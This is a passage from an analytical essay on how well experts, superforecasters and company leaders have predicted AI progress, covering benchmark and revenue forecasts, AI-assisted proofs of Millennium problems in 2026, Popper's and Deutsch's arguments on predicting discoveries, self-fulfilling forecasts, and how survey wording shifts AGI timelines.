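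The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a more careful attempt to record what experts expect. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, who describe it in a 2025 paper of the same name, recruited 339 experts: highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The experts answer a new set of questions each month, as do a group of superforecasters and a sample of the public. On many questions, each person gives a median and a range. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Tetlock and Narayanan helped to design the panel.

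In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student in the field several days. The median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, who sits on the panel, AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

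The panel's forecasts of time horizons looked too low even sooner. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Eighteen days after the survey opened, and before it closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours.

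The experts' figure almost exactly matches the old trend. A horizon of 1.5 hours that doubles every seven months reaches 3.4 hours by the end of December. If it doubles every four months, the pace other forecasters had already adopted by then, it reaches 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six.

### Theorems ahead of schedule

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. Several groups had predicted when AI would prove important new theorems or solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each:

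| Forecasters | What AI would do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals | Even odds by 2066 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | The same | Even odds by 2037 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Solve an open problem of Millennium Prize standing | Even odds by about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Solve a Millennium Prize problem, or give substantial help | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
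| Todd, 2025 | The same | 7% by December 2027 |

The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of 277 experts. In September 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October, OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of other open problems. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, was solved in November. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes a proof that Anthropic released that month, which solved a problem long seen as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

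The median researcher in December 2024 had therefore expected to wait about 30 years for something that took less than two. A median doesn't show how likely the researchers thought an early solution was, so we can't say they had ruled one out. The LEAP experts did give a probability, 10%, and a single surprise at those odds would not prove them badly calibrated. But they also thought it more likely than not that no Millennium problem would be solved by 2030.

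The exact terms of a question can decide whether a forecast has failed. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI to solve a Millennium problem independently and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The question can't resolve until a journal publishes a qualifying proof, however long that takes.

Mathematicians were surprised as well. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses to OpenAI's October results. Tim Santens had thought one of the theorems "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two unrelated problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict in July 2025 that AI would soon make this kind of progress, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

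### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who already believed in rapid progress have a better record, although they didn't all err in the same direction. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Most came from its newsletter and social media followers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results:

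| Measure | Level when the survey began, or soon after | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

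The forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too optimistic about SWE-bench. Their worst miss was revenue, which was nearly double their forecast. The survey had shown them an out-of-date starting figure (the true one was about $6.4 billion). But revenue then grew almost fivefold in a year, which hardly anyone would have guessed even from the correct figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

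*AI 2027* overestimated the overall pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measurable prediction with events. In February 2026 they estimated that progress was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they revised this to about 75%. At those rates, progress that takes a year in the scenario would take about 18 months and 16 months, respectively.

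The predictions in AI 2027 varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. AI was also speeding up research less than predicted, partly because the forecasters had overestimated how much it was helping when they wrote the scenario.

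Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they averaged them. When they weighted every prediction equally, rather than every category, the mean pace in February was 75%. Their median forecasts had also been later than the scenario's dates, so they should have expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the scenario. Even so, few other published forecasts from early 2025 were as detailed or as accurate.

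### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from several groups. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He estimated that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

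Todd also discusses five of his own forecasts from LEAP. Three were on course to fall within his ranges, and AI progress far exceeded the other two. In March 2025 he had also described what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued, and he now thinks he underestimated the pace of progress in about half of those descriptions.

Superforecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, though by less than Todd suggests. Todd reports that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the two had passed $100 billion by July. But Axios reported in October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that OpenAI's widely quoted $70 billion included all the money customers paid through its partners. The corrected figure is about $50 billion. Adding Todd's estimate of $65 billion for Anthropic in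 September gives $115 billion, still well above the forecast. Anthropic also counts partner sales in full, and if this inflates its figure by the same proportion as OpenAI's, the total is about $96 billion. That is still above the forecast, but the companies may have passed $90 billion later than July. The correction also makes Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading AI companies look even more excessive.

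Todd takes a more favorable view of company leaders' forecasts than AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had graded five, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. Amodei's prediction fits Todd's rule quite well, since AI did come to write nearly all the code at many companies, only later than he said, but Musk's doesn't. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't show whether Todd or the website is right about company leaders in general.

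Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or total employment by now. This is consistent with the revenue figures. Even $115 billion is only about 0.1% of the world economy, so AI companies could earn twice what everyone forecast without visibly changing GDP. But it doesn't take much skill to predict that the economy will change little in a year or two, and a forecast of no change would have scored just as well.

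### Why the misses lean one way

Todd attributes his underestimates of AI progress partly to a change of trend. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. This explanation also fits the LEAP experts' time-horizon forecasts. But it can't explain the errors in the tournament or the 2022 survey, because those forecasters had already underestimated progress made before 2024.

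Another explanation is that people misread test scores. If AI goes from 2% to 4% on a hard test in six months, a forecaster may expect it to keep gaining two points every six months and reach 10% two years after the first score. If the score is actually doubling every six months, it will reach 32% by then. Near the top of the scale, progress slows because the last few problems are often the hardest, so forecasts tend to be too high. The AI Digest survey allows a rough check of this explanation. Its forecasters overshot only on SWE-bench, where scores were already high, and undershot on Cybench and OSWorld, where scores were low. But they were right about FrontierMath, which also started low, and the explanation doesn't apply to forecasts about revenue or Millennium problems.

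Memory and publicity also distort how we see past forecasts. People remember Simon's chess prediction but forget his colleagues who made none. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said it was time to panic if AI solved Millennium problems, and he complains that people now deny ever having doubted it. The tournament and LEAP are less prone to this distortion because the organisers recorded the questions and answers in advance.

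Timing biases even these records. Before 2030, a forecast for that year can prove too slow but not too fast. The LEAP experts' FrontierMath forecast, for example, has already proved too slow. A fairer test uses only forecasts whose dates have passed. On that test, the tournament's AI forecasts were too slow, the AI Digest forecasts were close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue, and *AI 2027* was too fast. The errors still lean towards being too slow, but much less than the headlines about mathematics suggest.

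### One error or many?

The tournament's four AI surprises may amount to only one, because all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If the speed of language model progress alone decided all four, the chance could have been as high as that of the least likely outcome, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts.

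The results favour the experts as the better forecasters by about 65 to 1 if they are treated as four separate tests, but by less than 4 to 1 if they are treated as one, which is weak evidence. The number of people who made the mistake also adds little evidence, because the tournament's forecasters had read one another's arguments.

The errors about FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium problems probably overlap in the same way. Todd says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas, and anyone who shared that belief would have been wrong about several of these questions at once. The error about revenue is more independent, because revenue depends on what customers will pay as well as on what AI can do.

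Successful forecasts also overlap when they rest on the same judgement. In 2025, someone who assumed that the faster trend would continue could have beaten most experts on a dozen questions. Her correct forecasts would all reflect that one judgement, and if the trend slowed, she could be wrong about all of the next dozen.

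## Whether new knowledge and self-influencing events can be predicted at all

Two arguments from the philosophy of social science imply that AI forecasts would have limits even if the forecasters had excellent records. One is that nobody can foresee what people will discover. The other is that people's reactions to a forecast can change what happens.

### Popper's argument

Karl Popper aimed *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) at thinkers who claimed to have found laws of history, above all Marx. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, takes the argument from Popper's own summary:

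1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that works the way theoretical physics does.
5. So the search for laws of history, which Popper called historicism, fails.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper defends it briefly by saying that anyone who knew today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. In a longer defence, he imagines a machine that predicts by calculating. To predict the result of a calculation it hasn't finished, the machine would have to finish it, so the prediction would come no earlier than the result. Popper thought the same was true of a society of scientists.

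McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to lead to mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would learn about growing more food.

Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under certain conditions, such as how a particular tax cut will affect growth over the next year. He argued against sweeping predictions, such as that capitalism must give way to socialism. A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive is closer to the sweeping kind, because its arrival may be decades away and depends directly on what researchers discover.

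### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, calls such claims prophecy. He said in an interview with Joe Walker, *Against Bayesianism*, that a legitimate prediction rests on a good explanation, whereas a prophecy depends on knowledge nobody has yet. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power. Even if she had heard about it, she might have concluded that people would burn much less coal and oil after 1950 and that the planet wouldn't warm. She would still have been wrong, because she couldn't have foreseen the movement against nuclear power.

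By this standard, saying that people will solve a problem "within X years" is prophecy. Adding a probability doesn't help much. Deutsch accepts probabilities that come from an explanation, such as those for impacts from the asteroid belt, but he rejects Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. In *The Unknowable Future*, Zender quotes Deutsch's claim, from one of his books, that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" that new knowledge will affect. On this view, a forecast of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2035 would be no better founded than a prediction of the date it will arrive.

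Armstrong and Sotala cite Deutsch's further claim, made in 2012, that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the study of what knowledge is and how people get it. If he is right, human-level AI has to wait for a philosophical idea that nobody has had. Writing in *Superintelligence* in about 2022, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio similarly saw no scientific basis for predicting when it will arrive, but his reasons were not philosophical. He argued that research can stall for a long time, as it has on unifying the forces of physics, or leap ahead after a breakthrough, as it did with deep learning. He was still confident that machines smarter than people are possible, because brains are machines.

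Deutsch doesn't keep to his own rule. He told Walker he admired a book that asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984 and answered that it wouldn't. He praised its explanations and said it was only five years out, though the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, seven years after the book's date. The book made a dated forecast about a whole society, and Deutsch counted it as a success because it gave good reasons. An AI forecaster who gives good reasons for a rough date deserves the same leniency.

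His claim about epistemology is also a claim about future knowledge, since it assumes that nobody will find a way to build AI without the philosophy. Predictions that something won't be discovered have a poor record too. Zender recalls that in 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson declared that scientists had already found all the more important laws of physics. Relativity and quantum mechanics soon followed. If Popper is right that nobody can predict discoveries, then nobody can rule them out either, so Popper's argument doesn't support people who are sure that human-level AI is far away.

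### Knowing when without knowing what

Popper's contradiction arises only when a forecast includes the content of the discovery. In 1900, nobody could have predicted the theory of relativity without already having it, but a physicist could have predicted that her colleagues would soon have to revise their ideas about motion and light, because she could see problems with the existing ones.

People often predict roughly when they will learn something without knowing what they will learn. In 1990 the scientists of the Human Genome Project planned to read the three billion letters of human DNA within 15 years, and in 2003 they announced that they had finished. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs are another example, since solar panels became cheaper through many inventions that no forecaster could have described in advance.

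How much a forecaster can say depends on what people know beforehand:

| What people know | Example | What a forecaster can offer |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and a method | Reading the human genome, in 1990 | A date, give or take a few years |
| The goal but no method | Proving a famous conjecture | A very wide range of dates |
| Neither | Nuclear power, in 1900 | Nothing specific |

Deutsch takes his example from the bottom row, where his argument is strongest. Human-level AI belongs higher up because it has been a stated goal since the 1950s. People who think current methods will be enough, given more computing power, put it in the top row, while those who think something important is missing put it in the middle.

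### Effort and insight

Armstrong and Sotala make a similar distinction between grind, or routine effort, and insight. In their view, even creative work can be predictable effort. Video games, for instance, often come out late, but rarely absurdly late. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come, and harder still for AI because nobody knows which insights are missing. An early arrival would be more likely if any one of several different ideas were enough, but Armstrong and Sotala wanted good grounds for assuming that.

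An example shows why effort is easier to predict than a single big idea. Suppose a machine needs one big idea, which is equally likely to come at any moment and takes 20 years on average. There is a 10% chance that it comes within about two years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 46. Now suppose the machine instead needs 20 small ideas, one after another, each of which takes a year on average and is just as unpredictable relative to that average. The expected wait is still 20 years, but there is an 80% chance that it will be between about 14 and 26 years, because the short and long waits mostly cancel out.

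So effort may just consist of many small insights. Armstrong and Sotala make a similar point about Moore's law, in which the work of many engineers in many fields averages out to steady growth. A forecaster who extends a trend in AI has to assume that progress needs many modest new ideas, and that it isn't blocked by a single hard one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed, as an example of insight. They asked how anyone would even begin to estimate when someone would prove it. They suggested that its age might mean a proof wasn't close, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict such things. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.

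In 2012, someone could have estimated the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from how long other conjectures had stayed open. Davidson's prior for AGI included such a figure, a yearly chance of about 1 in 170 that a famous mathematical conjecture is settled. At that rate, half of them are settled within about 118 years, and 37% are still open after 167 years, the age at which the Riemann hypothesis was proved. The chance of a proof between 2012 and late 2026 was about 8%. If the yearly chance is constant, a conjecture's age doesn't indicate how close a proof is. The 1-in-170 figure is rough, partly because people forget conjectures that are settled quickly.

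An 8% event is not unusual, but 2026 as a whole was. Six of the seven Millennium problems were open when the year began, and AI systems helped to settle two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, before December. If each problem had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, the chance of two or more being solved in the same year would be about 1 in 2,000. The old rate had almost certainly stopped applying, because mathematicians had a new tool. Deutsch warns about this kind of failure. A base rate for discoveries can work for a century and then fail when somebody finds a better way to make them.

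Close observers had little warning of the date. In August 2026, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. The proof came about three months later, almost three decades before the median date that AI researchers had given in 2024 for a result of that importance. This supports Armstrong and Sotala's view that it is hard to predict when an insight will come. It also shows that experts can expect an insight too late, which people tend to forget when they use the difficulty of prediction as a reason to expect delay.

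The way Alpöge found the proof makes insight and effort harder to separate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in an easier area of mathematics and steered the work towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Besides those insights, the work took months of repeated attempts, and written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). No person could have supplied that much effort. If companies can make more attempts at an insight by running more computers, the number of insights per year may become easier to predict, even if nobody can say which problem will be solved next.

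Human-level AI might still depend on an insight of a different kind. Nobody has stated exactly what AI still lacks, and no program could certify that somebody had found it. Riemann, by contrast, had stated his conjecture exactly, and a computer could check any proof of it. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers certified it within a day by confirming that the code proved the right statement and running the proof through several independent checking programs.

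The proof is also weak evidence against Deutsch's view that the missing ability is creating new explanations. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026), Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, says that a proof that satisfied the computer would very probably satisfy him too. When asked whether he understood the proof, he answered "Not yet". Until mathematicians have worked through it, they can't say how much is new explanation and how much is an enormous recombination of things they already knew.

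### Forecasts that change events

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast about people can influence the event it predicts. Popper called this the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose father abandoned him because of a prophecy, which Oedipus later fulfilled by killing his father without recognising him. The term covers forecasts that help to cause an event as well as those that help to prevent it.

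The sociologist Robert Merton made the first kind famous in 1948 as the "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his example, a sound bank fails because customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Marx's forecast of revolution may have been of both kinds. McDonough argues that it helped to defeat itself, because capitalists could read it and change their practices. In Russia, however, revolutionaries read Marx and started a revolution. Nobody knows how large either effect was, because historians can't observe what would have happened without *Capital*.

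In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of the models that governments used to plan policy. He argued that a pattern in past data may break when a government starts to rely on it, because people base their decisions on what they expect governments to do. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and companies expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. In the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together, though oil prices were also a cause.

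### A forecast that allows for its own effect

If people react to forecasts, it may seem that no public forecast can be right except by luck. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that this doesn't follow. Suppose a well-known forecaster publishes a probability *p* that a company will build a certain AI system by 2030. Investors read it and adjust their spending, so that the true chance becomes 0.2 + 0.5*p*:

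| Published forecast | True chance after investors react | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20 points too low |
| 20% | 30% | 10 points too low |
| 40% | 40% | None |
| 60% | 50% | 10 points too high |
| 80% | 60% | 20 points too high |

The correct forecast is the value of *p* that equals the chance it produces. If *p* = 0.2 + 0.5*p*, then 0.5*p* = 0.2, and *p* = 0.4. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that at least one such forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and people's reactions change smoothly. For a probability, a graph can show this with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting chance on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100%. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the resulting chance and is therefore correct.

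When the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a government will ban the system if the published chance is 50% or more, and the true chance is 70% without a ban and 10% with one. Any forecast of 50% or more triggers the ban and lowers the true chance to 10%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 70%, so every published forecast is wrong.

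More than one forecast may also be correct. Suppose investors will fund the project only if the published chance of success is at least 30%, and that the true chance is 60% with their money and 10% without it. The forecaster would then be correct whether she published 60% or 10%. She can't use calibration to choose between them, yet her choice decides whether the project gets funded.

The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but finding it requires knowing how people will react. If the forecaster in the table is right about AI but overestimates how strongly investors respond, and so believes the chance is 0.2 + 0.7*p*, she will publish 67%. The true chance will then be 53%.

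### Chips, investors and governments

Moore's law is the best-documented case of a technology forecast that helped make itself come true. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. The American chip industry's trade association used the law as the baseline for its published technology plans, so that suppliers, investors and governments could prepare for the same dates. This makes the law's success weaker evidence for extending trends in general, since thousands of engineers were working to sustain this one.

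Shared belief can't make a forecast come true without technology capable of doing what was forecast. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason and hold conversations. The United States and Britain responded with large programmes of their own, but none of the programmes produced such a machine.

For AI, even the direction of the effect is unclear. Sarma and colleagues think that optimistic forecasts may speed up development by attracting money and talent, and that pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment. They add that either kind may provoke regulation that changes the course of development in unintended ways. They don't estimate the size of any of these effects. One anonymous forecaster on a website surely has almost no effect. The head of an AI company who gives a date has more influence, because the date is partly a plan and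 partly a way to raise money for it. Forecasters also copy one another, so a thousand of them together may influence investors whom no single forecaster would.

Reactions to forecasts also affect measurements of progress. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which resembles Lucas's argument and holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If companies train their models to do well on a popular test, a forecast of rapidly rising scores may come true while the scores become a worse guide to what the models can do.

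### Forecasting AI means forecasting people

Climate scientists have long faced a similar difficulty. Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, observe that most of the uncertainty about warming by 2100 comes from what people will do rather than from the physics. Climate scientists therefore make separate forecasts for several possible futures, such as a gradual shift towards sustainability or resurgent nationalism, but don't say how likely each one is. Ćirković and Walker complain that this leaves policymakers without the number they most need.

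AI forecasters could divide their work in the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2036 if investment keeps growing, and 10% if it collapses. If she is 90% sure that investment will keep growing, her overall forecast is 55%. If she is only 50% sure, it is 35%. The 20-point gap comes entirely from how sure she is about investment, which an economist might judge better than an AI researcher. If her two figures were 60% and 50%, the same drop in confidence would lower her forecast by only four points.

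This complicates Armstrong and Sotala's ranking, which treats AI forecasts and social science predictions as separate. An AI timeline usually contains forecasts about investors, voters and governments. If its date depends heavily on those forecasts, it can't be much more reliable than they are. Long-range social forecasts also contain AI timelines. An economist who predicts employment in 2045 has to assume something about what machines will be able to do by then, even if she only assumes that nothing much will change. If every AI timeline deserves less confidence than any prediction in social science, her prediction can't deserve much either.

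## Whether success on near-term questions carries over to human-level AI

Human-level AI has not arrived by most definitions, so no forecast of when it will arrive has come true. Anyone who trusts such a forecast is relying on skill the forecaster has shown on other questions.

Some skill at near-term questions probably carries over, because long-range forecasts often use the same models as short-range ones. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2032 because time horizons double every four months must also expect a particular horizon next June. If the doubling stops, she will find out years before 2032. Habits that help with near-term questions, such as noticing new evidence and admitting ignorance, also help at any range. Tetlock's nuclear proliferation specialists beat the base rate at both 10 and 25 years.

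But near-term results expose wrong models more easily than they confirm right ones. Suppose one model predicts steady progress to human-level AI by 2032, and another predicts the same progress until 2029 and then a long plateau. If both give an 80% chance that some test score will pass 90% next year, the result can't help anyone choose between them. A forecaster could build up an excellent record until 2029 using the wrong model. If instead one model gave 80% and the other 20%, a score above 90% would multiply the odds in favour of the first by four.

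Forecasts of human-level AI also look further ahead than forecasts of next year's test scores, so wars, recessions and new laws have more time to make them wrong. Human-level AI is less clearly defined than a test score. Next year's scores depend mostly on methods that AI companies already use, but human-level AI may need an ability, such as reliable long-term memory, that those methods can't provide.

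Sarma and colleagues conclude in their RAND report that skill at short-range forecasting may transfer poorly to long-range questions. They point out that AI researchers know about AI but not about forecasting, that superforecasters have the opposite problem, and that nobody has data showing which kind of expertise matters more. This is sensible, but some of their evidence is weak. They repeat the finding that experts' AI timelines look just like everyone else's, which Grace had traced to a misread spreadsheet column ten years earlier. They also cite the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters and experts still disagreed about the risks of AI after months of discussion. Some of them must be wrong about the long run, but the disagreement doesn't show whether the people with better short-run records are right.

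### Sixty-nine years between two wordings

In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question was about AI that can, without help, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The survey team combined the answers to each question into a single forecast:

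| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so full automation of occupations should come no later than machines that can do every task. Yet the researchers' median forecast for full automation was 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of people.

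Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the question is whether machines "could be built", which is about capability alone. In the 2022 survey, AI Impacts told people who got the question about tasks to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have made the same mistake as Sarma and colleagues and imagined every employer replacing its staff. Or perhaps actual jobs, such as nursing or plumbing, bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't.

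The wording also had a large effect on the near dates. Counting from 2023, asking about occupations rather than tasks made the wait 3.5 times as long for a 10% chance and almost four times as long for a 50% chance. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the answers to both questions and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. People who quote only the answers about tasks therefore report a 50% chance by about the date when the combined answers give 20%.

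AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results of the 2024 round in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Earlier dates alone would not resolve the contradiction, since both medians had already moved earlier between 2022 and 2023.

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes an even plainer contradiction, in a survey that participants in the 2022 tournament answered after it ended. The survey asked about the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. Superforecasters gave a median of 3% for this happening before 2100, but 3.8% for it happening by 2070 when the survey called it "transformative AI". Experts gave 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100, and consistent individual answers would have produced consistent medians. At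 least some people therefore contradicted themselves, and the label seems to have affected their answers more than the extra thirty years did.

### Dates from 2027 to 2050

With answers this sensitive to wording, a date means little without its definition. These are some of the most prominent recent forecasts:

| Forecaster | What will exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the LEAP panel, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
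| Median superforecaster on the LEAP panel, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A "superhuman AI researcher": a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, January 2026 | AI that performs like a Nobel laureate in several fields | Within one to two years |
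| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, by April 2025 | AGI, with no shared definition | Within five years |

The panel's dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute. Sarma and colleagues report Amodei's forecast. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, cites the three company heads.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecast because a METR study estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up research by an amount their scenario did not reach until five months later. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Everyone in the group now thinks one will probably arrive in 2027.

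Here a near-term measurement changed a longer-term forecast, as it should if both depend on the same process. But METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of only 1.3 times, which would have given the group much less reason to change its dates.

A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is compatible with the panel's AGI in 2050, because AI could be better than people at AI research and still be worse at selling houses or teaching children. But the two forecasts reflect a disagreement about how quickly AGI would follow automated research. Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. The panel's dates leave room for more than twenty years between the two.

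News reports can introduce another definition. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts think "superintelligent" AI may arrive as soon as next year. Superintelligence is well beyond human level, and "may" could mean either a 5% chance or a 60% one.

### Experts against superforecasters

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast when a single AI system would meet four conditions. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions well in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn an old Atari game from no more than about 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster expected this in 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The median expert expected it in 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2097. The two groups were further apart on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that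 AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance and experts gave it 45.5%.

Months of discussion did not bring the groups together. On the date question, the standard deviation of the medians fell by 38% among superforecasters but rose by 35% among AI specialists. On the question about Bostrom, it fell by 42% among superforecasters but tripled among AI specialists. Only nine specialists answered the date question and only five answered the one about Bostrom, so one or two people could have caused the increases. The superforecasters' agreement isn't strong evidence that they were right, because they may have settled on the same mistake.

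Events since then have not clearly shown which group to trust. The experts did better on the tournament's AI questions, but if the surprises had a common cause, this favours them by less than 4 to 1. A reader who started with equal trust in both groups would then give the experts less than 80% of the weight. Averaging the two medians with 80% of the weight on the experts gives 2049, compared with 2053 at equal weights. The shift would be smaller if skill at forecasting test scores did not carry over completely to forecasting dates decades away.

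By 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did. They had also raised their ratings of AI's impact more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters may have learned from underestimating AI in the tournament, but the panel has different members and uses a different definition, so comparing the two is only suggestive.

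### Progress on average and progress on everything

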